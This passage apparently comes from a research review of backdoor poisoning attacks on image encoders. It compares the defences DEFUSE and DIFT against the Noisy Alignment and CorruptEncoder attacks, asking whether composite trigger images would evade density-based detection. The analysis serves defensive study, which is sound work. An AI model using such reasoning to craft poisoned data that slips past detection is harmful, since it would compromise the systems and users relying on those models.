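None of these defences has published results against Noisy Alignment, even though Chen and colleagues proposed that attack a year before their own defence, DEFUSE. Noisy Alignment's poisoned images are composites that place the trigger on pictures of many different things, so they might not form the tight cluster that density methods need. But DIFT's reported success against CorruptEncoder, which also uses composites, is a reason to think they would. Screening should be less affected by how the attacker built the training images, because DEFUSE checks the features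 of test images, and a successful attack has to make those features misleading when the trigger is present.
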